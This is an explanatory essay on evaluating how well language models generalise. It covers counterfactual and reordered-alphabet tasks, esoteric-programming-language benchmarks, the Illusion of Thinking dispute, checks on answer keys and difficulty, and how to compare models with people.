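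A tester also cannot be sure that a changed condition is new to the model. Base 9 appears in textbooks, and code that draws rotated objects probably exists online. If a model has seen some of this material, the gap between its performance on the familiar and changed tasks will understate how much it depends on familiar conditions.

Wu and colleagues assume, without testing people, that people can adapt to the changed conditions if they have enough time. Pleiss and colleagues similarly assume that chess players can find the legal moves in any position. Both assumptions are plausible, but without human scores we can't tell how much of a gap comes from the extra difficulty.

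### The argument over reordered alphabets

In one dispute, researchers tested people as well as models on letter-string analogies. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Critics objected that the ordinary alphabet is very common in training data, and repeated the test with its letters in a different order. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the reordered alphabet, while people did about as well as before.

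Their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and, in another version, replaced the letters with symbols. They also borrowed Wu and colleagues' idea of a comprehension check, asking for the letter that comes next in the new alphabet.

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu attributed the models' errors to difficulty with counting. One of their problems uses a reordered alphabet that contains "k w b f z t" and, later, "q a h v g m". If "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", what does "k w b f" change to? The last letter moves two places, from *v* past *g* to *m*. Two places after *f* is *t*, so the answer is "k w b t". A solver has to see the analogy and also count places in an unfamiliar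 list, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in lists.

Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used mainly to look up letters' positions in the alphabet. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The tables of errors imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It did almost equally well with a new alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorized the published problems.

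However, the comparison doesn't isolate counting. GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. GPT-4 with code also failed nine of ten problems that involved extending a sequence by two places. It assumed a step of one instead of using the code to measure the step. Webb and colleagues interpret this as more evidence of trouble with counting, but noticing the size of the step is arguably part of seeing the analogy.

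Some of the problems also have more than one defensible answer, so they aren't valid in the sense used here. Suppose "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w". The intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j". Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 followed another rule that fitted the example.

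Lewis and Mitchell disagree with Webb and colleagues partly about which ability the test should measure. We know by heart that *m* follows *l* in the ordinary alphabet, but we have to look up the next letter in a new one, so the variant contains an extra step. Webb and colleagues can argue that a weakness in counting isn't a weakness in analogy, though Lewis and Mitchell can reply that people manage this step. The comprehension check helps to decide between them on the simplest problems. If a model can name the next letter but can't solve an analogy that needs only the next letter, difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for the failure.

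### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have changed the picture for this test. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' reordered-alphabet test to five recent models, with 600 problems for each step size:

| Solver | Steps of one place (%) | Steps of two places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
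| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People, in Webb and colleagues' experiment | – | 51.5 |

GPT-5.4 has essentially solved the test, scoring 89% on steps of one place even at its lowest reasoning effort. The problems have been online since 2023, so the model may have seen them. Testing it on a new alphabet would be an easy way to check. Long and colleagues didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much lower the models score on the altered one.

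The weaker models had particular trouble repairing a sequence that contains one wrong letter. With steps of two places, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. The answer key may partly explain these low scores. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 such problems in the earlier experiment, and 16 of its answers followed another rule that fitted the example.

Recent evidence on arithmetic comes from smaller open models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication of one- to ten-digit numbers in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every base-10 addition problem was solved at least once. Base-7 multiplication had the worst result of the four combinations, with an average of 40% of problems never solved. Answers also had a length limit, which long multiplication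 in an unfamiliar base is more likely to reach.

Given several attempts, these models could often find the right answer in base 7, but they couldn't do so reliably. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but 98% at least once in 32 attempts. A tester's conclusion about whether it can do the task would therefore depend on how many attempts they allow.

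Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found one reason why a model may not use an ability it has: it treats an unusual question as a routine one. They asked small reasoning models questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?", where the answer is 12. The models usually answered immediately, without checking. Forcing the response to begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to trigger longer, self-correcting reasoning, improved performance by up to 60%.

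Small models still did poorly in 2025 on questions whose premises contradict common knowledge. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a balanced test set but 41.2% on questions of this kind. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so this kind of training doesn't remove the problem by itself.

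The recent test most similar to the changed Python task swaps the meanings of familiar operators. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote out the formal rules of a small version of the language C, then swapped the meanings of plus and minus, "less than" and "greater than", and so on. Under these rules, 2 + 2 is 0. The programs look exactly as before and have the same number of tokens. A model could translate a program back by swapping the symbols before running it.

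Eleven leading models of the time predicted the final values of a program's variables with up to 90% accuracy under the normal rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the rules changed and the programs became more complex. The median program length was 19 lines in the set written by people and 794 in the set generated by a program, so the largest drops reflect both unfamiliar rules and much harder programs. A tester can isolate the effect of the rules by comparing results on the same program under the normal and swapped meanings.

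## Moving the same problems into a rarely used programming language

Thimmaiah and colleagues kept a familiar programming language and swapped the meanings of a few operators. A tester can also keep only the problem, such as reversing a string, and have the model solve it in a different, rarely used language. The tester can then check the answers by running the model's code in an interpreter for that language.

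Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, did this with 80 short problems and five esoteric languages, which people invented as curiosities and hardly anyone uses for real work. The problems form four tiers of 20, from printing a greeting to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Each comes with six hidden tests, and a program counts only if it passes all six. To estimate how rare each language is, Sharma and Chopra counted the public repositories tagged with its name on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

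| Language | What a program looks like | Repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100 |
| JavaScript | Ordinary code | 648,084 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | Strings of eight symbols | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of commands that run in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2 |
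| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5 |

Python has about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and moves a pointer along the row. This one repeats whatever the user types:

| Python | Brainfuck |
|---|---|
| `print(input())` | `,[.,]` |

The comma reads one character into the current cell. The brackets repeat the commands between them until that cell is zero, which marks the end of the input. On each repetition, the full stop prints the character and the comma reads the next one.

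Addition is much harder, although it is still one line in Python. The program `>[-<+>]<` adds the second cell to the first, one unit at a time. But a number such as 999 is read as three separate characters and is too big for one cell, so a full solution has to add digit by digit and handle carries and minus signs.

### Results without tools

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The best result in an esoteric language was GPT-5.4's in Befunge-98, where it solved nine problems (11.2%). No model solved a problem above the easiest tier in any of the esoteric languages.

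For that best result, GPT-5.4 could revise each program up to five times. The feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests, so a program could have passed by printing the expected answers. The best score with the tests hidden was 8.8%.

Putting three solved examples in the prompt raised the best score in each language by an average of 0.8 points. Across all five models, the examples led to only five more solutions in 2,000 attempts. Examples have helped more in other languages, such as Pyth, where Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% by adding model-written solutions that people had checked. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth's similarity to Python.

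The score of zero for Whitespace probably reflects difficulty producing invisible characters more than difficulty solving the problems. Sharma and Chopra say that their examples gave away no test answers, but the three Whitespace examples they list are all problems from the benchmark. If the list is right, a model could have solved three problems by copying from the prompt, and none did. Models often added visible text, such as a heading or an explanation, and the interpreter rejected it, although Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters. Even if the interpreter had ignored those characters, the spaces in that text might have broken the programs.

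### Rarity and difficulty change together

Esoteric languages are hard by design, so a low score could come from their difficulty as easily as from their rarity. A Brainfuck program that adds two integers can take thousands of symbols, and one wrong symbol can break it. Someone who gets one symbol in a thousand wrong will write the five-symbol program above correctly 99.5% of the time, but a 2,000-symbol program only 14% of the time.

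In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't reduce leading models' scores to single digits. AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made new mathematical discoveries. Models also write good code in Rust, a mainstream language with less code online than Python. In a test of long mathematical expressions, scores fell gradually as difficulty grew, whereas in EsoLang-Bench they drop to zero above the easiest tier. They conclude that rarity is probably the main cause, but accept that proving it would take an experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it appears in a model's training data.

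The reply isn't convincing. A solver that can find the good idea an olympiad problem requires may still be bad at the long, error-free bookkeeping a Brainfuck program requires. Several of the systems behind the discoveries also tried many candidates and checked them automatically. Rust is rarer than Python, but its inventors designed it for practical use, so the good scores in Rust fit the difficulty explanation just as well. We would also expect scores to drop suddenly to zero when programs get longer and a single mistake fails the whole problem.

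The repository counts don't match the scores either. Befunge-98 has far fewer repositories than Brainfuck, but models did better in it, perhaps because it has built-in commands for reading and multiplying whole numbers. Sharma and Chopra's best evidence for a link is that models wrote runnable but wrong programs in the more common languages and unrunnable ones in the rarest. But they count Befunge-98 among the more common languages and Whitespace among the rarest, although Whitespace has more repositories. The pattern also may not be stable, since the March version of *EsoLang-Bench* attributed 59% of the errors in Shakespeare to programs that started running and then failed. In the main text of the revised paper, Sharma and Chopra call the languages' exotic design the more important of the two causes.

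None of this shows that rarity has no effect. To measure it, a tester could put Brainfuck's commands into familiar notation:

| Brainfuck | The same step in Python |
|---|---|
| `>` | `p += 1` |
| `+` | `t[p] += 1` |
| `[` … `]` | `while t[p]:` … |

A model allowed to use only these Python statements, and similar ones for the other commands, would have to do the same bookkeeping as in Brainfuck. If it scored much higher in Python, Brainfuck's unfamiliar notation would be the likely reason for the gap. The tester could also replace Python's keywords with invented words, which would make the language rare but keep it easy to program in.

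### Agents that write Python to produce Brainfuck

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested coding agents, models with tools for editing files and running commands, on the same problems. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times and submit up to three per problem. After each submission, it was told how many hidden tests had passed, but not what the tests contained.

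The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 |

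Kimi K2.5 scored 98.8% in Python and GPT-5.4 scored 100%. In the rarely used languages, they averaged 11.3% and 99.7%. A language's rarity again did not predict the scores. Every agent did worse in Brainfuck than in Whitespace, even though Brainfuck has 16 times as many repositories.

The two strongest agents often wrote a Python program, called a generator, to print the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code they needed instead of writing it themselves. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the instructions suggested it. In one session, Opus 4.6 wrote the first three Brainfuck programs by hand. Its handwritten program for adding two integers had 1,884 symbols and failed. It then wrote a generator, which printed a 24,500-symbol program that passed.

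The agent names the cells, and a generator keeps track of where the pointer is. To move from cell 2 to cell 7, the generator prints five `>` symbols. The agent can combine such steps into larger functions, such as one that adds two digits and carries, and reuse them in later problems.

When Sharma and colleagues banned generators (programs in a familiar language that output code in the rare one), Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. Generators in other familiar languages worked almost as well as those in Python. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust.

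Sharma and colleagues enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, which the agents could also have used in other ways, such as writing scripts to test their programs. The drop may therefore overstate how much the generators contributed.

Sharma and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of Whitespace. On the project's website, they report that the ban barely affected Whitespace because agents solved the problems without a generator. But according to the paper's appendix, Opus 4.6 built a generator before its first Whitespace problem, and Whitespace programs have to come from a generator because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt them.

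Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents written advice based on Opus 4.6's approach, but the agents' scores hardly changed. They then added a small library of helper code that contained no solutions. The number of Brainfuck problems solved rose from 12 to 64 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku 4.5. For Befunge-98, the only code in the library was a simulator of the language. GPT-5.4 mini already had an interpreter, but its score still rose from 11 to 64.

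### Generalisation or a way round the test?

The agents that used generators relied on their knowledge of Python, so their scores don't show that they can write Brainfuck well. Wu and colleagues had a similar concern about counterfactual tasks, where a model may translate a question back into its familiar form. However, writing a working generator requires understanding what the Brainfuck commands do. Human programmers also write tools to produce code they would rather not write by hand.

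Whether generators should be allowed depends on the purpose of the test. A company that needs working code in its own little-known language would be happy with a generator. A researcher who wants to know how much a model depends on familiar notation should ban generators, or at least report scores with and without them.

GPT-5.4's results on the 80 Brainfuck problems show how much the rules of a test matter:

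| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer once | 2 |
| Answer once after three solved examples | 2 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing test results | 5 |
| Work as an agent without generators | 29 |
| Work as an agent with generators | 79 |

A tester could use the first row to argue that GPT-5.4 can't program in an unfamiliar language, and the last row to argue that it can do so almost perfectly. Apart from the difference in tools, the first study also limited GPT-5.4 to 32,000 tokens per answer and had it start every problem afresh. The language instructions may have differed too, since a sample Shakespeare solution from the first study contains the line "You are 72", which the second study's instructions list as invalid.

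Extra attempts don't help every model. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run code on each problem, from three to unlimited. As the limit rose, Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero. A strict limit can therefore hide a difference between two models that appears under a generous one.

The tester should set the rules before seeing any scores, including whether the model may run code and in which languages, how many runs and submissions it gets, what feedback it receives, and whether it can keep its files. The same rules should apply when the problems are posed in a common language. Otherwise, the gap between the two scores will partly reflect the difference in tools.

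### New records in an obscure assembly language

GPT-5.4 scored close to the maximum in the version with tools, so that version can't show much about stronger models. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (November 2026) used a task on which a model can keep improving its result after it has found a solution. TIS-100 is a puzzle game about programming an imaginary computer with 12 small processors, each with two places to store a number and room for 15 lines of code. The language resembles assembly, the low-level code that controls a processor step by step, and even multiplication takes some planning.

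Wincon gave 16 models the game's manual and one scored attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 55, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 45.

The game also scores a working program on its speed and on the number of processors and instructions it uses. Players have competed on these scores for a decade and keep a public leaderboard. Wincon counted a program as a new best solution if it passed 100,000 tests and no player's program equalled or beat it on all three scores. The models found 133 such solutions across 18 puzzles, and three of them set outright speed records. Within days, players had improved on most of the models' programs.

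Wincon withheld the leaderboard during the test, but the models may have seen players' programs in training, so solving a puzzle is weak evidence of generalisation. The new best solutions are stronger evidence, because a copy of a program on the leaderboard wouldn't count as new. The three speed records are the most impressive. Many of the other new solutions may be compromises between the three scores that no player had bothered to try. The top two models scored only 77 and 78 on a scale where 100 means matching the players' records.

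The study shows that models can do original work in a little-used language, but not how much the language hurt their performance, because Wincon didn't test them on equivalent puzzles in a common one.

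## Checking that the variants are correct and no harder

A tester should check the answers to a new set of variants, and then their difficulty, before running any model on them. There is no point in matching the difficulty of a question that has no answer.

### Checking the answers

The tester should compute every answer twice, by different methods. For the template about boxes of eggs, someone who hasn't seen the formula could write a program that fills the boxes one at a time, removes the ones sold and counts the rest. If the two answers differ, either the formula or the wording is probably wrong.

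Some questions have many correct answers, as when several sequences of moves solve the same puzzle. The tester then needs a program that replays the moves and checks each one, and this program can have faults. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle and outlined a checking program for each. In one puzzle, red and blue pieces in a row have to change sides, and a piece may jump only over one of the other colour. The program they outline checks only that there is a piece to jump over, so it would accept a jump over a piece of the same colour. Running a checking program on some deliberately illegal solutions will expose faults like this.

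The next step is to confirm that an answer exists and, if the key lists only one, that it is the only one. A solver can do this for small puzzles by trying every possibility. Some puzzles also have a formula for whether an answer exists. Two jugs can measure out a target amount only if the target is no larger than the bigger jug and is a multiple of the capacities' greatest common divisor. Jugs of 3 and 5 litres can produce 4 litres, but jugs of 6 and 9 litres can't, because they can measure only multiples of 3. A search can also find the shortest solution, which later helps with matching difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) includes shortest solutions for 10,817 puzzles.

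A solver works from a formal version of the question, so it can't detect wording that doesn't match that version. People should therefore answer a random sample of the variants without seeing the key. In *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), three experienced contestants tried such puzzles, and one couldn't tell whether the number of speakers in a Gujarati dialogue mattered. After reading the contestants' comments, the researchers sorted 18 machine-generated puzzles into groups, including one for puzzles that nobody could solve from the information given.

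The sample also gives an estimate of the error rate. If people find no wrong answer keys in 100 variants, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because if 3% of the keys were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20. If they find none in 300, the rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### How wrong keys create a gap

Suppose that the originals all have correct answer keys, 3% of the variants have wrong ones, and a model answers 90% of each set correctly. Of 1,000 variants, 30 have wrong keys, and the model answers 27 of those correctly but is marked wrong. It therefore scores 87.3% on the variants and 90% on the originals. The wrong keys, rather than unfamiliarity, cause the whole 2.7-point gap. Adding more variants doesn't shrink the gap, because the share of wrong keys stays the same.

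Accuracy lost to wrong answer keys cancels out of the comparison only if the originals and the variants have the same share of wrong keys. The variants probably have more, because they are new, while the originals often come from well-known benchmarks whose users have had years to report mistakes.

A wrong answer key can also hide a gap. If the tester changes the numbers in a question but leaves the old answer in the key, a model that recalls the old answer will get credit for it.

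### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, shows what can happen without these checks. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles, each in increasing sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

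Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and near that point the models also began to reason less. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen fewer of the larger river-crossing puzzles because these were scarcer on the web.

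*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The study it replied to had counted every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure. A solver program would have shown immediately that the six-pair puzzle was impossible, because there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to place 12 people and a boat on two banks.

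The critics also objected to the length of the answers. Solving the puzzle with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 15 disks would need about 328,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Chan (2025) repeated part of the experiment and read the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say that the solution was too long to work out by hand, describe the correct method and then write a wrong list of moves without reasoning about it. This would explain why the models reasoned less on larger puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

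Lawsen's other objection was that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas solving the river-crossing puzzle requires a search. Claude's failure on the river-crossing puzzle, which takes fewer moves, is therefore weak evidence about what it had seen in training.

Most of the original collapses remained after Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. With eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they reached the length limit. In a corrected reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early without being cut off.

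*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks, but on river crossings that have a solution, it succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so the larger puzzle only repeats an easy routine.

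A small, constant error rate can cause a sudden collapse, as it can in long Brainfuck programs. A collapse therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is matching patterns, although Utsho and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results. A model that averages one mistake every 40 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, and Claude solved it almost every time. The models seem to have made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, perhaps because they had stopped working them out, as Chan observed.

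Newer models have done better on river crossing. In Utsho and colleagues' tests of six models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did well on it, but most of the models failed on taller Tower of Hanoi puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, because it has a solution at every size.

### Matching the difficulty

A variant with a correct key may still take more work than its original. Counting the work in each version will show this. Here are the counts for three versions of the problem about Mira's apples:

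| | Original | Invented symbols | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digits in the largest number | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words, numbers and symbols in the question | 19 | 26 | 29 |
| Definitions or rules to remember | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The arithmetic matches, but the variants are longer and give the solver more to remember. An easy fix for base 9 is to add "All numbers here, including the answer, are in base 10" to the start of the original, so that the two questions differ in only one number.

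Length and memory load can make a task much harder. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count words in paragraphs of at least 150 words, with five attempts at each problem. GPT-4o always succeeded when counting one word, but on only 30% of problems when counting six at once. In another task, adding 60 irrelevant sentences to word problems lowered DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 75% to 50%.

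Exam questions need particular care because their writers often choose numbers that are easy to work with. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Replacing its numbers with random ones will probably make the arithmetic harder, as may have happened in GSM-Symbolic. For grade-school problems, the paper suggests letting the model answer with an expression, which the scoring program then evaluates. A model could answer the egg problem with "84 ÷ 7 − 4", so it wouldn't lose the point for a slip in the arithmetic.

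### Tokenisation and strange strings

Invented words and symbols can make a variant harder even when all these counts match. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, and the model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. Developers build the list from character sequences that are common in text, so "chair" is probably a single token, while a random string such as "x7kq2m" may become five or six.

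This makes it hard for a model to tell how a word is spelled. In Malek and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o could count how often a word appeared in a paragraph every time, but could count a single letter only 15% of the time, even with five attempts. OpenAI's o1 was perfect at both, so a model can overcome the problem.

Strings of several tokens are also harder to copy. Malek and colleagues gave models logic problems in which the names were single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. They report that every model did best with single letters, but on formulas of medium complexity, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% with letters and 95% with random strings. GPT-4o scored 68% with letters and 55% with random strings.

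A tokenizer can also split a respelled word in an unhelpful place. In the Turkish puzzle, it might split "dilsiz" into "dil" and "siz", but split the respelled "luntud" into "lunt" and "ud", which hides the suffix. *UNVEILING* (2025) reports that models did better on linguistics puzzles with complex words after the researchers divided the words into their meaningful parts. Tokenisation may be part of the reason, but finding those parts is also part of solving the puzzle, so dividing the words revealed some of the solution.

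The simplest precaution is to run both versions through the model's tokenizer, if the developer makes it available, and choose replacements with the same number of tokens as the originals.

A control question measures how much difficulty comes from the strange strings themselves. It contains the same strings but, unlike a comprehension check, doesn't require the rule. In the Turkish puzzle, it could ask for the word for "salt", which the solver can copy from the examples ("tuz" in Turkish and "vid" in the respelling). If respelling lowers accuracy on this question too, the strings are causing some of the errors.

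The control should require as much copying as the real question. A model that copies a string correctly 95% of the time will lose 5 points on a control that needs one copy, but about 40 points on a real question that needs ten.

### Comparing with people

Testing people on the variants is a useful check because people don't read text as tokens and can say when a question makes no sense. If people who know the rule do equally well on the original and the variant, the variant is probably no harder in itself. A drop in their scores is more ambiguous, because people also rely on familiarity. For example, most people would add more slowly in base 9 than in base 10.

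Human scores can also show when a standard is unrealistic. Gary Marcus used the Apple study to argue against language models in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but he acknowledged that many people make mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

A time limit can determine whether scores fall on a variant. Suppose someone needs 10 seconds to solve a sum correctly in base 10 and 40 seconds in base 9. With a 30-second limit, they would score 100% in base 10 and zero in base 9, but with a two-minute limit they would score 100% in both. Testers should therefore set a generous limit and record how long each answer takes.

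Solving times can reveal a difference in difficulty even when nearly everyone answers correctly. In *LLMs as Deceptive Agents* (2025), 63 people solved puzzles in which they sorted words into categories. They took an average of 4.22 minutes on puzzles written by people, 5.21 minutes on puzzles a language model wrote in an adversarial role, and 2.40 minutes on puzzles it wrote without that role. A tester who used the model's non-adversarial puzzles as variants of the human-written ones would be comparing them with much harder originals.

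A few people are enough to show that variants are solvable, but not that they're equally hard. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) converted linguistics puzzles to a new format and tested them on two experienced contestants, whose overall scores didn't fall. A test with only two people could easily miss a moderate increase in difficulty.

To choose a number, the tester needs to know how much the difference between a person's two scores varies from person to person. If its standard deviation is *s* points, then to have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

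*n* = 7.84 (*s*/*d*)²

people. With *s* = 15, that is 18 people for a drop of 10 points and 71 for a drop of 5. Nobody should see both an original and its variant, since solving one would help with the other. Half the group can get the original of a given problem and the other half its variant, with the roles reversed for the next problem.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends calculations of this kind. It also requires reports to give the number of people and their qualifications. To get full credit, a report must also describe how the researchers recruited these people.

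### Variants that are easier than the originals

Malek and colleagues avoided the problem of harder variants by making theirs easier than the originals. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made the answers obvious while changing as little of the text as possible. They call the results "unpuzzles".

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, because the three numbers leave different remainders when divided by 3 and every meeting keeps the remainders different, so two colours can't both reach zero. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can then meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon on the island maroon.

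All ten models did worse on the easy versions:

| Model | Puzzles (%) | Unpuzzles (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

Extra difficulty can't explain these gaps. Many of the errors came from recalling the original puzzles' solutions. In 22 of its 97 answers, o1 was wrong and gave a solution almost identical to the original's. It got the chameleon question right, but only by using the original's argument about remainders, so some correct answers also relied on recall.

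Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models they tested scored 5 to 19 points higher on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle probably caused some of the errors on the unpuzzles. On this smaller set, o3 scored 73% on the puzzles, 75% on the unpuzzles and 80% on the rewritten versions, so it no longer did worse on the unpuzzles than on the puzzles.

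Some errors may also occur because a model treats a small change to a famous puzzle as a typing mistake and answers the original puzzle. People who know the puzzle might do the same. Stating in the prompt that the text is correct as written would help to distinguish these errors from failures to notice the change.

### Advice from a review of 445 benchmarks

The checks in this section all concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks. Only 53% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 32% compared models with people.

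Their advice applies directly to variants. They recommend measuring side skills separately, such as producing the required answer format, and adjusting for them. They also recommend verifying every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets, and reporting scores on both the adapted benchmark and the original.

Finally, they advise testers to check whether errors come from the ability being tested or from something else. If most wrong answers to respelled puzzles have the right suffix and one miscopied letter, the questions need repair before testers can conclude much from the gap in scores. Testers should examine errors on the originals just as closely, because correcting unfair marks only on the variants would make the gap look smaller than it is.

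## Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

Once the variants have passed these checks, the tester runs the model on them and records which answers are right and which are wrong. The tester can summarise these results in several ways, which measure different things.

### Four summaries of the same answers

Here are invented scores for four families. Each is the percentage of ten attempts that a model got right.

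| Family | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Average of variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Apples | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Cipher | 90 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Siblings | 70 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

The model averages 90% on the originals and 80% on the variants.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
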